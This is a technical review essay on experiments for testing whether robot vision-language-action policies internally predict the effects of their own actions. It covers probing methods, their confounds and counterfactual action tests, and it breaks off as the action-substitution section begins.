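# Empirical tests for action-effect prediction inside robot policies

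## What it means for a robot policy to predict the effects of its actions

A robot policy is a trained network that maps a robot's observations, and usually an instruction, to actions. The observations are mainly camera images, often with readings of the robot's joint positions. The instruction is a sentence such as "put the cup on the tray", and the actions are small commanded movements of an arm and gripper. The network passes its input through a stack of layers, and the vector of activations at a layer is the hidden state at that layer. A policy can choose good movements without predicting how they will change the next images. It is hard to tell from a policy's inputs and outputs whether it makes this prediction, because the prediction may exist only in its hidden states.

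Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), such as RT-2 and OpenVLA. Engineers make a VLA by further training a vision-language model, which already relates pictures to text, to output robot actions. Developers train a newer family of policies, world action models (WAMs), to predict future images or image features as well as actions. Policies in both families commonly output action chunks, which are short sequences of actions that come from one policy call and that the robot executes before the next call. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes OpenVLA-OFT, which computes several future actions in a single forward pass. If a chunk holds sixteen actions and the robot performs ten a second, the arm moves for 1.6 seconds based on one set of images.

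Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, write the difference between the two families as a difference in outputs. In simplified form:

VLA: actions = f(observations so far, instruction)

WAM: future observations, actions = f(observations so far, instruction)

Both functions take the same inputs, but the WAM also returns predicted images. Neither formula guarantees that these images follow from the predicted actions, meaning that different actions would have come with different images. The network needs a forward model for its images to depend on its actions in this way.

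### Forward models and direct mappings

A forward model takes the current state and an action and predicts the resulting observation. A policy maps observations to actions, and it can do this without containing a forward model. For example, a simple reaching rule could move the gripper a tenth of the remaining distance towards the cup in the image on every call. No part of this rule represents where the gripper will be next. If someone nudges the cup, the next image shows its new position and the rule still converges, so feedback replaces prediction here. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats explicit prediction and planning as optional parts of a robot system.

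The usual way of training a VLA does not require a forward model either. People operate the robot by hand, and an optimiser adjusts the network until its actions match theirs. The training loss compares only actions, so it does not penalise a wrong prediction of the outcome as long as the action is right. Lu and colleagues call most VLAs reactive because their training does not explicitly model how alternative actions would change future observations. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the training is mostly passive, meaning that someone else selected the data and the robot did not gather it by acting. A network trained this way will seldom see two different actions taken in the same situation, which is the comparison that would teach it what an action does.

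A forward model could still form inside a VLA, because the training objective does not rule it out and predicting actions in chunks may encourage it. The last action in a chunk has to suit a scene that no camera has yet recorded. For example, the gripper must close when its fingers will be around the cup. A network could manage this by predicting the scene or by reproducing the usual timing of a human reach. Both networks would output the same actions on ordinary cups in ordinary places, so telling them apart requires experiments designed for that purpose.

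### Self-caused effects and external change

Animals face a version of the same problem, and the standard terms for it come from a fly experiment that the German biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt described in 1950. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, use the experiment as the starting point for a theory of artificial agents. The fly stands inside a cylinder with vertical stripes. When the cylinder rotates, the fly turns with it by reflex, which steadies its view. When the cylinder is still and the fly turns voluntarily, the stripes move across its eyes in essentially the same way, but the reflex does not appear. If it did, it would counteract every voluntary turn and the fly would be unable to change direction.

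The fly still sees while it turns. The experimenters tested this by rotating its head through 180 degrees, which in effect swaps its eyes and reverses the direction in which the stripes seem to move. When the cylinder rotated, the fly now turned the wrong way. When the cylinder stood still and the fly began to turn by itself, it overcompensated and kept spinning, which it would not have done if it were blind during its own turns.

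The explanation that grew out of this work combines an efference copy with a forward model. An efference copy is a copy of the outgoing motor command that is available to the animal's own prediction or perception. A forward model uses the copy to predict the sensory change that the movement will produce, and the nervous system subtracts this prediction from the signal from the eyes. Suppose the fly turns right at speed v. The stripes move across its eyes at −v, the prediction is −v, and the remainder is zero, so the reflex does not start. With the head inverted, the stripes move at +v but the prediction is still −v, so the remainder is 2v. The reflex responds as it would to a cylinder rotating to the right and turns the fly further right, which increases the remainder.

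The spinning fly is consistent with this account but does not prove it. A stabilising reflex that uses no copy of the motor command would also make the fly spin if the sign of its feedback were reversed. Mittelstaedt himself pointed out in 1951 that the behaviour did not require an efference copy. Physiologists have since found substantial evidence for efference copies in many animals, but through other experiments. A robot policy can similarly mislead its testers by behaving as if it had a forward model when it has none.

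Von Holst named the two parts of a change in observation that the fly has to tell apart. Reafference, or the self-caused effect, is the part due to the agent's own action. Exafference, or external change, is the part that would have happened without the action. In his example, the same receptors in the skin and joints respond when a person shakes a tree branch and when the wind shakes the branch against the person's hand.

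Wilkins and Stathis turn this into a formula by comparing an action with the null action, the action of doing nothing, which they write as ∅. Let x be the current observation and let X′(a) be the next observation that would follow action a. The self-caused effect of a is then:

δ(a | x) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x]

Here E is the expected value, the average over all possible random outcomes. The self-caused effect is the expected next observation after the action minus the expected next observation after the null action, with both starting from the same state.

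Suppose a conveyor belt carries a cup 3 cm between two observations when the robot does nothing. If the robot pushes the cup in the direction of travel, the cup moves 5 cm. The push caused 5 − 3 = 2 cm of that movement, and the remaining 3 cm are external change. If the robot instead grips the cup and holds it in place, the cup moves 0 cm, so the hold caused 0 − 3 = −3 cm. Successive images of the held cup look the same. A system that measured its effect as the difference between successive images would therefore attribute 0 cm to the hold, and it would attribute all 5 cm to the push.

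The phrase "from the same state" matters because an average over many states may not describe any of them. Wilkins and Stathis give the example of an agent that tries to step forward. If the space ahead is free, the agent moves one unit, and otherwise it stays put. If the space is free 70% of the time, the average effect of stepping is 0.7 units, a distance the agent never moves. In any single state, the effect is either one unit or zero.

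The definition requires someone to choose a null action. Wilkins and Stathis suggest the action that uses the least energy. On an arm that takes motor torques as commands, that means zero torque, which lets the arm sag under its own weight. On an arm that takes positions, the natural choice is to command the current pose. The same push therefore has a different measured effect on each arm. The definition also assumes that the external change is the same whichever action the agent takes, which statisticians call parallel trends. In the example, the belt must carry the cup 3 cm whether or not the robot pushes. If the push tips the cup over and it rolls, 2 cm is still the correct difference between the two outcomes, but the cup's total movement is no longer the sum of separate contributions from the belt and the push.

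A physical robot either pushes a cup or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes, and the effect of the push has to be estimated. Wilkins and Stathis train a network to estimate such effects from experience. In a simulator, an experimenter can observe both outcomes by restoring a saved state and running it once with the action and once without.

Subtracting a null-action baseline also avoids an error that can arise when the fly's scheme is applied to machines. A robot that attributes only its forward model's prediction errors to the outside world will treat whatever stayed constant during training as its own doing. Wilkins and Stathis discuss a two-legged walking robot whose forward model was learned on flat ground. The robot coped with slopes by treating prediction error as a sign of external influence. But its forward model had also learned to include the effect of gravity, which the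 robot's actions don't cause, so the robot would fail to steady itself on Mars.

### Four claims about prediction

Researchers who write that a policy "predicts the effects of its actions" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A modest version of the claim is that the future can be read from the policy's hidden state. Experimenters test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from hidden states, such as the cup's position one second from now. A probe can succeed even if the policy makes no prediction, because the cup's current position and the belt's speed largely determine where the cup will be. If the policy encodes both, the probe can do the extrapolation itself. A probe on the hidden state should therefore be compared with a baseline that has access only to the current observation.

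Even a good prediction of the future may have nothing to do with the action. Lu and colleagues separate forward dynamics, the probability of future observations given the present and an action, from what they call visual planning, the probability of future observations given the present and an instruction. If the instruction affects the world only through the action, the two have a simple relation:

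p(future | now, instruction) = Σₐ p(future | now, a) · p(a | now, instruction)

The left-hand side is an average over the actions the demonstrators tended to take. If every demonstrator who saw the cup in a certain place pushed it, the sum has a single term and the two kinds of prediction are the same, so no number of ordinary runs can distinguish them. A network can then learn that cups in this place soon move 5 cm without learning that the push causes 2 cm of that movement.

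The claim that the prediction depends on the action is therefore stronger. To test it, an experimenter substitutes a counterfactual action, one the policy did not choose, and checks whether the prediction changes as the real outcome would. On the conveyor, replacing the push with the null action should move the predicted cup back by 2 cm. A 2 cm change in the wrong direction fails the test, as does a blurred prediction. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this property intervention sensitivity and requires the change to be stable and "directionally meaningful". The paper lists it separately from long-horizon coherence because a model can produce smooth, believable futures that don't depend on the action.

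A policy might also contain an accurate, action-dependent prediction that no later computation uses. Whether the prediction influences behaviour is a causal question, so the appropriate test is an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or hidden state with everything else held fixed. The experimenter alters the predicted future, for instance so that the cup ends up on the floor, and records whether the action changes. Chu and colleagues also distinguish a prediction's influence on behaviour from its quality. Their example is a weather emulator, which may simulate the atmosphere very well but has no planner attached to it.

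The last claim is that some mechanism in the policy compares the prediction with the observation that arrives. In the efference-copy account, the fly's nervous system makes this comparison. To test for it, the experimenter perturbs the sensory feedback, for example by stopping the belt without warning, and looks for surprise, meaning a measured discrepancy between what the policy predicted and what the cameras recorded. An odd image can disturb a network that made no prediction about it, so the test also needs a playback control, in which the experimenter replays the same images when the policy's actions did not produce them.

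A policy can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. It could compare each arriving image with a prediction that ignored its action, as when a network detects that the belt has stopped but does not estimate what its own push contributed. Another policy could use an excellent forward model to choose its pushes but never check whether its predictions were right.

Engineers have a practical reason to ask whether a policy predicts the effects of its actions. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) notes that a system downstream of a VLA may have no information about which future states the model considered or how confident it was. The question also matters to researchers on machine consciousness. In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues derived a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. One of these is embodiment, which *Agentic Large Language Models*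 (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as having a model of how a system's outputs affect its inputs, which helps the system separate changes it caused from changes in the world around it. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a 2026 statement by Butlin, Long and colleagues recommends using the indicators to update credences about consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) proposes a related indicator that includes surprise when learned regularities fail, so for that indicator it also matters whether the policy compares its predictions with what happens.

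### Where a prediction could live in different policies

Policy designs differ in where they could keep a prediction and how long it could last. Recurrence, stored images and extra outputs all change what researchers can test for.

| Policy | Where a prediction could be during a call | What reaches the next call |
|---|---|---|
| Single-frame VLA | Hidden states only; no training signal asks for the future | Nothing |
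| Policy with memory | Hidden states and the memory itself | Past images, text summaries or a recurrent state |
| Policy with an auxiliary prediction loss | Hidden states that the prediction loss has shaped | Nothing, unless the policy also has memory |
| WAM that predicts while acting | Explicit future images or features, as well as hidden states | Nothing, unless the design stores the prediction |

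A single-frame VLA receives the current images and the instruction and returns an action chunk. It can learn to predict the effects of its actions only as a by-product of learning to imitate, and any prediction it makes is lost when the call ends.

Some forms of memory are more useful for prediction than others. RoboFlamingo, one of the systems in *Towards Agentic Robots*, passes successive image-and-text features through an LSTM, a recurrent network whose state vector carries over from step to step. The vector that helped produce the last action is therefore still available when the next image arrives, and it could contain both a trace of the command and a prediction of its result. MEM, another system in the survey, keeps a short video history for its low-level policy and text summaries of past events for its high-level one. If two stored images show the gripper in the same place, the policy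 needs an efference copy to tell whether it commanded no movement or commanded one and something blocked the arm.

With an auxiliary prediction loss, developers add a branch that generates future observations from the policy's hidden states, and train the policy on the sum of an action loss and a prediction loss. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) explains that the branch can be removed after training, leaving only the part that outputs actions. According to *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), Fast-WAM similarly keeps the video training but skips the prediction when the robot acts. There is strong initial reason to expect that predictions can be read from such a policy's hidden states, because training pushed those states to support them. This doesn't show that the predictions depend on the robot's action, since the branch may have learned only what usually happens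 next. Nor does it show that they influence the robot's behaviour, since the training may have improved the policy merely by making it encode objects and motion better.

Zhang and colleagues count these policies as WAMs, and the policies fit the broad definition of a WAM. For testing, it matters whether the policy still computes a future while the robot is moving. If it does, the prediction is one of the policy's outputs, so testers don't need a probe to find it. How the prediction relates to the action depends on the architecture. In some designs, a video model generates the future from the image and the instruction, and an inverse dynamics model then works out which actions would lead there. UniPi, which extracts actions from generated video plans, is one example. Because these designs generate the future before any action, the predicted future influences the action by construction and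 cannot depend on it. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) notes that such cascaded designs pass mistakes in the imagined frames on to the actions uncorrected, and that the quality of the actions never trains the video generator.

Joint designs such as DreamZero generate video and actions together in one network, and the prediction loss also trains the part that outputs actions. Because the two outputs share an origin, they are likely to agree on ordinary runs. That agreement could mean that the predicted video depends on the actions, but it could also mean that the network has only learned which videos and actions go together. Picture quality doesn't show which explanation is right, since the same survey reports that physical understanding is poor across leading video generators and uncorrelated with visual realism.

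To compare a prediction with incoming feedback, any of these designs must also carry information about the prediction from one call to the next. Suppose a policy carries nothing over. At one call it receives an image, outputs a push, and perhaps computes that the cup will be 5 cm further along. At the next call, everything it computes depends only on the new image, the instruction, and any random noise that the action generator draws afresh. If two runs with the same instruction arrive at exactly the same new image, the hidden states will be identical up to the noise, even if the policy predicted that image in one run and something else in the other. No signal inside the network can therefore distinguish the fulfilled prediction from the failed one, however good the prediction was. The same argument applies to a WAM that generates a detailed video of the future and discards it before the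 next call.

The comparison requires information to be carried from one call to the next. This can be the prediction itself, or the previous observation and action, from which the policy can compute the prediction after the feedback arrives. The information can also be carried outside the network. Some robots report the last commanded gripper position alongside the measured one, and a policy that receives both has a crude efference copy in its input and can detect that the arm fell short. Engineers can also write a program that saves a WAM's predicted frames and compares them with the camera images, in which case the program makes the comparison without the network.

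Action chunks lengthen the delay before a policy receives the results of its actions. The policy is not called while the robot executes a chunk, and images that arrive during that time go unprocessed unless other software handles them. In the example of sixteen actions at ten per second, the result of the first movement reaches the network 1.5 seconds late, mixed with the results of the other fifteen. A policy that carried over a prediction for only the next tenth of a second would have no matching observation to compare it with at the next call.

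## Reading future observations from a policy's hidden states

A probe is the easiest tool for finding a prediction inside a policy, because the experimenter only has to record hidden states and can leave the policy unchanged. But the probe itself can extrapolate the future from the present state, so most controls in a probing experiment test whether the policy or the probe computed the prediction.

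### The steps of a probing experiment

The experimenter first runs the policy on a set of episodes and saves its activations. Several studies use OpenVLA, an open VLA from 2024 with seven billion parameters. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenVLA's language backbone as 32 transformer blocks plus an embedding layer, which gives 33 layers to record from. At each layer, every token (a patch of the image or a piece of text) has a vector of 4,096 numbers. Experimenters often average these vectors over the tokens to get one vector h(t) per layer at each time step t. Averaging keeps the probe small, but it discards most of the information about which part of the image each vector came from.

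The probe predicts a target y at a horizon of K control steps after the hidden state. The target could be the cup's position or a vector that summarises the camera image at that time. In LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, the robot usually takes 20 control steps a second, so K = 30 is a second and a half.

A linear probe has the form ŷ = W h(t) + b. The experimenter fits the matrix W and offset b by minimising the squared error on the training episodes, usually with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. A nonlinear probe replaces the matrix with a small neural network, which can do more than weight and add the numbers in the hidden state, and so can do more of the computation itself.

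The usual score for a continuous target is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ is the probe's estimate and ȳ is the average true value over the test set. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that does only as well as always answering with the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Suppose that in five test frames the cup goes on to move 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm, and the probe estimates 0.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.5 cm. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the average of 2 cm add up to 10, so R² is 0.9.

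The test frames must come from episodes that the probe did not train on. Two frames a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical, so training on one gives the probe nearly the correct answer for the other. Lu, Li and colleagues therefore assign whole episodes to either training or testing.

The experimenter can use a permutation test to check whether the probe's score could be due to chance. The experimenter shuffles the targets so that each hidden state is paired with the future of some other frame, refits the probe, and repeats this many times. If the real score beats nearly all the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance. But a probe given only the time elapsed in the episode would also pass this test, because elapsed time carries some information about what happens next. To learn whether the policy contributes anything, the experimenter has to fit the same kind of probe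 to simpler inputs and compare the scores.

Probes can score surprisingly well on simple inputs. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) probed several policies and vision encoders on 311,719 frames from 1,400 successful and failed LIBERO episodes. The probes predicted an estimate of eventual success, which rises towards the end of a successful episode and is zero throughout a failed one. On new episodes of familiar tasks, the best layer of OpenVLA reached an R² of 0.76, while features from an untrained random projection reached 0.56, so only the difference of 0.20 needs to be explained by what the network learned.

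### Probes for the present state

Lu, Li and colleagues used probes to read the present state of the scene, not its future. Their robot performed ten LIBERO tasks, all of which involve picking up a black bowl and placing it on a plate. They collected five successful episodes per task, and software detectors labelled every frame with 224 statements about objects, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and 12 statements about the action, such as whether the gripper is holding the bowl. They removed labels that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames. They trained one probe for objects and one for actions at each of the 33 layers. Accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers and clearly lower at the embedding layer.

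The team had expected object relations to appear in earlier layers than action states, but found no such pattern. They suggest that the task was too easy for the probes. The objects other than the two black bowls start in the same places in every task, and the bowl always goes to the plate, so few of the labels vary much. Accuracy can also overstate how well a probe detects rare events. If a statement is true in 3% of frames, a probe that always answers "false" is right 97% of the time. The weaker results at the embedding layer suggest that constant answers don't fully explain the accuracy, since a probe there could have given them too.

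Lu, Li and colleagues paired each hidden state with labels for the same moment, and the relations they describe are mostly visible in the camera image. A policy can therefore encode "the bowl is on the plate" just by retaining information from its input, so even a perfect result would not be evidence of prediction.

A probe may not even be reading the object it appears to report on. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, trained linear probes to report how far a drawer was open from the hidden states of OpenVLA and of SmolVLA, a smaller VLA. On ordinary runs the average error was 3.9 mm for OpenVLA and 5.6 mm for SmolVLA. The experimenters then set the simulated drawer to positions across a 160 mm range while the robot held the same pose, and measured a gain:

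g = change in the probe's estimate / change in the true position

A faithful probe has a gain of 1, meaning its estimate changes as much as the true value does. For a moving drawer, the gain was 0.15 for OpenVLA and 0.18 for SmolVLA, so when the drawer moved 160 mm, the OpenVLA probe's estimate changed by only about 24 mm. For a rotating faucet, the gains were 0.05 for OpenVLA and 0.02 for SmolVLA.

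The probes seem to have relied on cues that normally change along with the drawer. On ordinary runs, a model given only the elapsed time and the robot's configuration, and no image, can predict the drawer's position to within 1.5 mm. Kim and colleagues note that this does not prove the probes used the same cues, and that some of the failure may come from unfamiliar images, since a drawer is rarely open beside an arm that has not yet pulled it. The same pattern did not appear with a mug that could stand anywhere, because the probe's error was already large on ordinary runs. The drawer result is still a reason for caution about probes that predict future observations, because they have the same cues available.

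### Why the target is the change in the image

An obvious way to test for prediction is to ask a probe for the next image embedding, e(t+1), where e(t) is the vector that the policy's vision encoder produces from the image at time t. The trouble is that the next embedding is nearly a copy of the present one. A probe that simply returns e(t) gets

R² = 1 − (mean squared change in e) / (variance of e)

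If a quantity has a variance of 100 and its mean squared change over one step is 1, using its current value as the forecast gives an R² of 0.99. Copying also works well for object positions. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, probed OpenVLA-OFT for where two mugs would be after the next eight-step action chunk. For the white mug along one horizontal axis, using the estimate of its current position as the forecast gave an R² of 0.82. Their best linear probe, which also received the action chunk, raised this only to 0.86.

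The remedy is to predict the difference:

Δe = e(t+K) − e(t)

Copying the present observation now means predicting no change, which scores at most 0, so any positive score requires some information about what will change.

This target also has drawbacks. The difference over a single step is small and mostly noise, so even an excellent predictor would score low. An averaged embedding also doesn't show what moved, and the largest moving thing in the picture is often the robot's own arm. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, a probe that received the hidden state and the commanded chunk predicted the gripper's displacement with an R² of at least 0.98, which is unsurprising because the command largely determines where the gripper goes. A probe can therefore score well on image change if it has information about the arm's next movement but none about the cup.

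Encoders that have never controlled a robot can also support predictions of change. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) trained a small network on frozen vision encoders to predict how the task-relevant state in LIBERO would change over the next ten steps. V-JEPA 2, which learned from video, gave a lower error than DINOv2 and SigLIP, which learned from still images. The paper calls what it measured a "policy prior", meaning knowledge of how scenes usually evolve when a robot succeeds at its task. The experiment contained no policy, so this knowledge did not come from a forward model inside one.

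### The OpenVLA transition study

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, to test whether a network that learned only to imitate actions had also learned how its environment changes. Like potential critics of Lu, Li and colleagues, they considered it trivial to find the present scene in the hidden states, since the image contains it, so they looked for the transition instead.

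They took 400 episodes (66,931 steps) from the LIBERO dataset, 100 from each of its four suites. At each step they recorded OpenVLA's activations at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 and averaged them over the image patches. The target was Δe at horizons of 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. For every combination of layer, horizon and suite, they trained a linear probe and a two-layer nonlinear probe. Some probes received only the hidden state, and others also received the current embedding. They split the data chronologically, with 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. The paper does not state that whole episodes stayed on one side of the split, so some test frames may come from scenes that the probes had trained on.

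The best probe for each suite and horizon had these R² scores on the test data:

| LIBERO suite | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Molinari and colleagues attribute the rise with K to noise in the target, which dominates at one step and matters less over longer spans. Scores did not improve significantly at horizons beyond 30 steps, and they fell after about 100. The best probes at K = 1 all read from layer 7, while those at K = 10 and K = 30 read from layer 15 or 22, so the paper places the prediction in the middle of the network. All eight of the best probes at the two longer horizons also received the current embedding, so their scores cannot be attributed to the hidden states alone.

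Of the 128 possible probes, 123 had a positive R², and each of these beat its shuffled-label controls at p < 0.01. Linear probes scored higher than nonlinear ones in 42 of 48 comparisons. Scores were noticeably higher on training data than on test data (0.68 against 0.52 for the Goal suite at K = 30), which is common when a probe has many weights. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 weights for every number it predicts, and the 47,000 training steps contain much less independent information than 47,000 independent samples would, because they come from about 280 episodes of near-duplicate frames.

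The main comparison was between probes with access to hidden states and probes that received only the current embedding. The best probes with access to hidden states outscored the best embedding-only probes in every suite and at every horizon, and most of the confidence intervals did not overlap. The paper concludes that OpenVLA "encodes an internal world model" and that the probes were not merely learning the transitions themselves.

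Molinari and colleagues repeated the comparison on other versions of the model. In an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, the embedding-only probes sometimes did better. In versions with further training on LIBERO, the hidden-state probes usually did better, but by less than in the main model. The researchers infer that broad pretraining builds the world model and that narrow training adds little. Comparisons between versions are loose, though, because each version's probes predict that version's own embeddings, so a change in the vision encoder changes the target as well as the hidden states.

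### Other explanations for the scores

The comparison shows that the coming change is easier to read from OpenVLA's inner layers than from averaged image features. But that could happen without a forward model, and the horizon is one reason to doubt that the probes read the effects of an action. OpenVLA outputs one action per call, so at K = 30 it has produced only one of the thirty actions the robot will take before the target frame. A good score at this horizon reflects a forecast of how the whole episode usually continues. The effect of the current action is most prominent at K = 1, where the scores are lowest.

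The paper's own mathematics points the same way. Suppose the next embedding depends on the current embedding and the action, and that a fixed policy π chooses the action:

e(t+1) = G(e(t), a(t)), with a(t) = π(e(t))

Substituting the policy into the first equation gives e(t+1) = F(e(t)), which no longer contains the action. A forward model approximates G, but Molinari and colleagues prove a theorem about F. They show that, given enough data and enough features, a linear readout can recover any fixed function of the state K steps ahead. The features must be rich enough, but they need not come from a network that predicts, so a network without a forward model could also supply them. A probe that learns F learns only what happens after the policy's usual action.

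Hidden states also contain information about the action, which the embedding-only baseline lacked. Jeong and colleagues restored 404 saved simulator states and ran 32 action chunks from each, the policy's own chunk and 31 slight variations of it. A linear probe that received the hidden state but not the chunk still predicted how far the mugs would move, with R² between 0.66 and 0.91. They explain that the policy's chunk is a function of the hidden state, so the probe can pick up the chunk's effect from there. The link between the movement and its result comes from the probe, which learned it from thousands of simulated outcomes.

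The strength of this explanation for Molinari and colleagues' probes depends on which tokens were averaged. OpenVLA's hidden state has to encode the action at the position where the model emits it. But the paper describes an average over image patches, which come before the instruction in OpenVLA, so the image tokens cannot contain information about the instruction, as Kim and colleagues point out. If the average covered only image tokens, two episodes with the same picture and different instructions would have identical averaged hidden states, and the probe would give the same forecast for both. The probe could then reflect the usual next action in that scene, but not the particular action the instruction calls for.

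In that case, averaging may have weakened the baseline, because an average of raw patch embeddings loses detail about where objects are. The later layers let patches exchange information before the average, so the averaged hidden state can preserve facts such as "the gripper is just above the bowl". Those facts describe the present, but they help a probe predict future observations.

Linear probes can also read task progress from a policy's hidden states. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) labelled each frame of a successful episode of length T with the fraction of time remaining, 1 − t/T, and trained a linear probe to predict it from π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The probe reached an R² of 0.83 on successful runs. The same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model underneath π0.5, reached 0.69. Learning to output actions thus made progress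 easier to read, and Molinari and colleagues found the same kind of advantage over plain embeddings.

The stage of a task alone can predict a good deal about the next second. In a pick-and-place task, the gripper descends early on, rises with the object around the middle, and moves away from the plate towards the end. A probe that reads the stage from the hidden state can therefore predict the average change for that stage. This is also consistent with scores rising with K, because the stage is much more useful for predicting the next second and a half than the next twentieth of a second.

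None of these accounts easily explains why the advantage is weaker in the versions trained further on LIBERO. More training on the same tasks should, if anything, make the next action and the stage of the task easier to read from the hidden states. The changed embeddings may be responsible, but the published comparison is not enough to determine whether they are.

Molinari and colleagues propose translating the probe's forecast into human-readable features, so that a person or a program can veto an action whose expected result is undesirable. This requires a forecast that reflects the consequences of the particular action. If the forecast reflects only what usually happens, it will look normal when the policy is about to do something unusual, which is when a veto would be useful.

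### A probe that reports a habit

Suppose a robot works with a cup and a tray. In half the recorded frames, the cup is to the left of the tray, and the robot always pushes it about 2 cm to the right over the next K steps. In the other half, the cup is already on the tray, and the robot leaves it there. The movement varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm.

A probe trained on these frames only needs to read whether the cup is left of the tray. It outputs "2 cm right" if so and "0 cm" if not. Its mean squared error is 0.04 and the variance of the true movement is 1.04, so its R² is 1 − 0.04/1.04, or about 0.96. It does equally well on new episodes, and probes trained on shuffled labels all score far lower.

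Now the experimenter uses only scenes with the cup on the left and varies the instruction. The robot pushes the cup right in a third of the runs, leaves it alone in a third, and pushes it left in a third. Ignoring the small variation, the cup moves 2, 0 and −2 cm. The probe always predicts "2 cm right" because the cup is always to the left of the tray. Its squared errors are 0, 4 and 16, which average 6.67. The variance of the true movement is 2.67, so R² is 1 − 6.67/2.67, or −1.5. The probe now does worse than one that always predicts "no movement", which its score on ordinary episodes did not reveal.

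A probe that decodes the action would still predict correctly after the instructions change. It reads the direction of the coming push from the hidden state, and it learned during training that cups move the way robots push them. To detect such a probe, the experimenter can place the cup against a fixed block, so that it cannot move, in scenes where the policy still tries to push it. A probe that converts pushes into movements will predict 2 cm of movement. If the policy computes that the cup will stay put, its hidden states may encode "no movement", and a probe trained only on free cups might be able to decode it. A correct prediction would be good evidence that the policy computed this, provided the block was absent from the probe's training data.

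### A stronger design

A better experiment would give the baseline the current embedding and the executed action, and measure what the hidden state h adds:

gain = R²(h, e, a) − R²(e, a)

The baseline should also receive the instruction, the robot's joint configuration and the elapsed time, since all of these can help forecast an ordinary run. It needs the patch embeddings before averaging, or at least a summary that preserves locations. It also has to let the action's effect depend on the scene, because closing the gripper does something different when a cup is between the fingers. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, a probe that added a term for the action chunk to a term for the hidden state predicted the mugs' movement with R² of 0.80 to 0.95. Letting the chunk's effect depend on the state raised this to 0.90 to 0.98. A baseline without such interactions would do worse than the hidden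 state for reasons unrelated to whether the policy predicts the effects of its actions.

Even a positive gain could come from a powerful probe, so language model researchers use control tasks to measure probe capacity. They invent a target that the network had no reason to compute, train the same kind of probe on it, and subtract the resulting score from the real one. Unlike shuffled labels, the invented target still follows a rule that the probe could learn. For a robot policy, the target could be the cup's movement under made-up physics, such as cups sliding away from the nearest red object. If the probe predicts made-up movements as well as real ones, the hidden state probably supplies only the positions and the probe computes the movement.

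The experimenter should also test the probe on tasks it has never seen, so that it cannot succeed by memorising a routine for each task. In Zhang, Nie and colleagues' study of eventual success, the best R² for OpenVLA fell from 0.76 on new episodes of familiar tasks to 0.55 on unfamiliar tasks. The best features on familiar tasks came from layer 7 of the language model, but on unfamiliar tasks they came from the vision backbone, which processes the image before any of the layers that compute the action.

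Testing on unseen tasks does not rule out a probe's reliance on task progress, though, because progress generalises across tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues turned their probe into a monitor that flags a run when its estimated progress falls behind the usual pace. Its AUROC, the probability that a failed run receives a higher failure score than a successful one, was 0.91 in simulation and 0.90 on tasks missing from its training data. Guessing would give 0.5.

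Zhang, Nie and colleagues controlled for time by comparing only frames from the same task and time step. Their probe of π0.5 still picked the frame with the better outlook about 92% of the time, against 50% for shuffled labels. The same control can be applied to future observations by scoring the predicted change only within groups of frames that share a task, time step and visible stage of the task. Matching the time step alone is not enough, since at step 80 one robot may already be carrying the cup while another is still reaching for it.

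Finally, the test set needs episodes in which another action replaces the usual one, and the recorded hidden states must reflect the replacement. If an experimenter records the hidden state and then overrides the motor command, the hidden state still reflects the policy's original choice. A forecast of "2 cm right" would then be correct for the push the policy intended, and counting it as an error would be unfair. The experimenter can instead change the instruction so that the policy chooses differently, or feed the substitute action into the network and record the hidden states that follow. Scoring predictions for these substituted actions is a separate problem.

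Like this design, Jeong and colleagues' study uses held-out episodes, measures individual objects, and compares many chunks from the same restored state. However, the alternative chunks went to the probe and not to the policy, so the probe had to learn their effects from the simulator. Every probe in the comparison also read OpenVLA-OFT's hidden states. If the same probe received the chunks and features from a plain vision encoder instead, the difference in score would show how much of the prediction depends on the policy.

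## Substituting actions the policy did not choose

If a prediction depends on an action, changing the action should change the prediction. An experimenter can test this by holding the observation fixed, substituting an action the policy did not choose, and comparing the change in the prediction with the change the new action would cause in the world.

Let f(s, a) be the outcome of action a in state s, and let f̂(s, a) be the model's prediction from an observation of the same state. For an original action a and a substitute a′, the test compares two differences:

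true response: Δ = f(s, a′) − f(s, a)

predicted response: Δ̂ = f̂(s, a′) − f̂(s, a)

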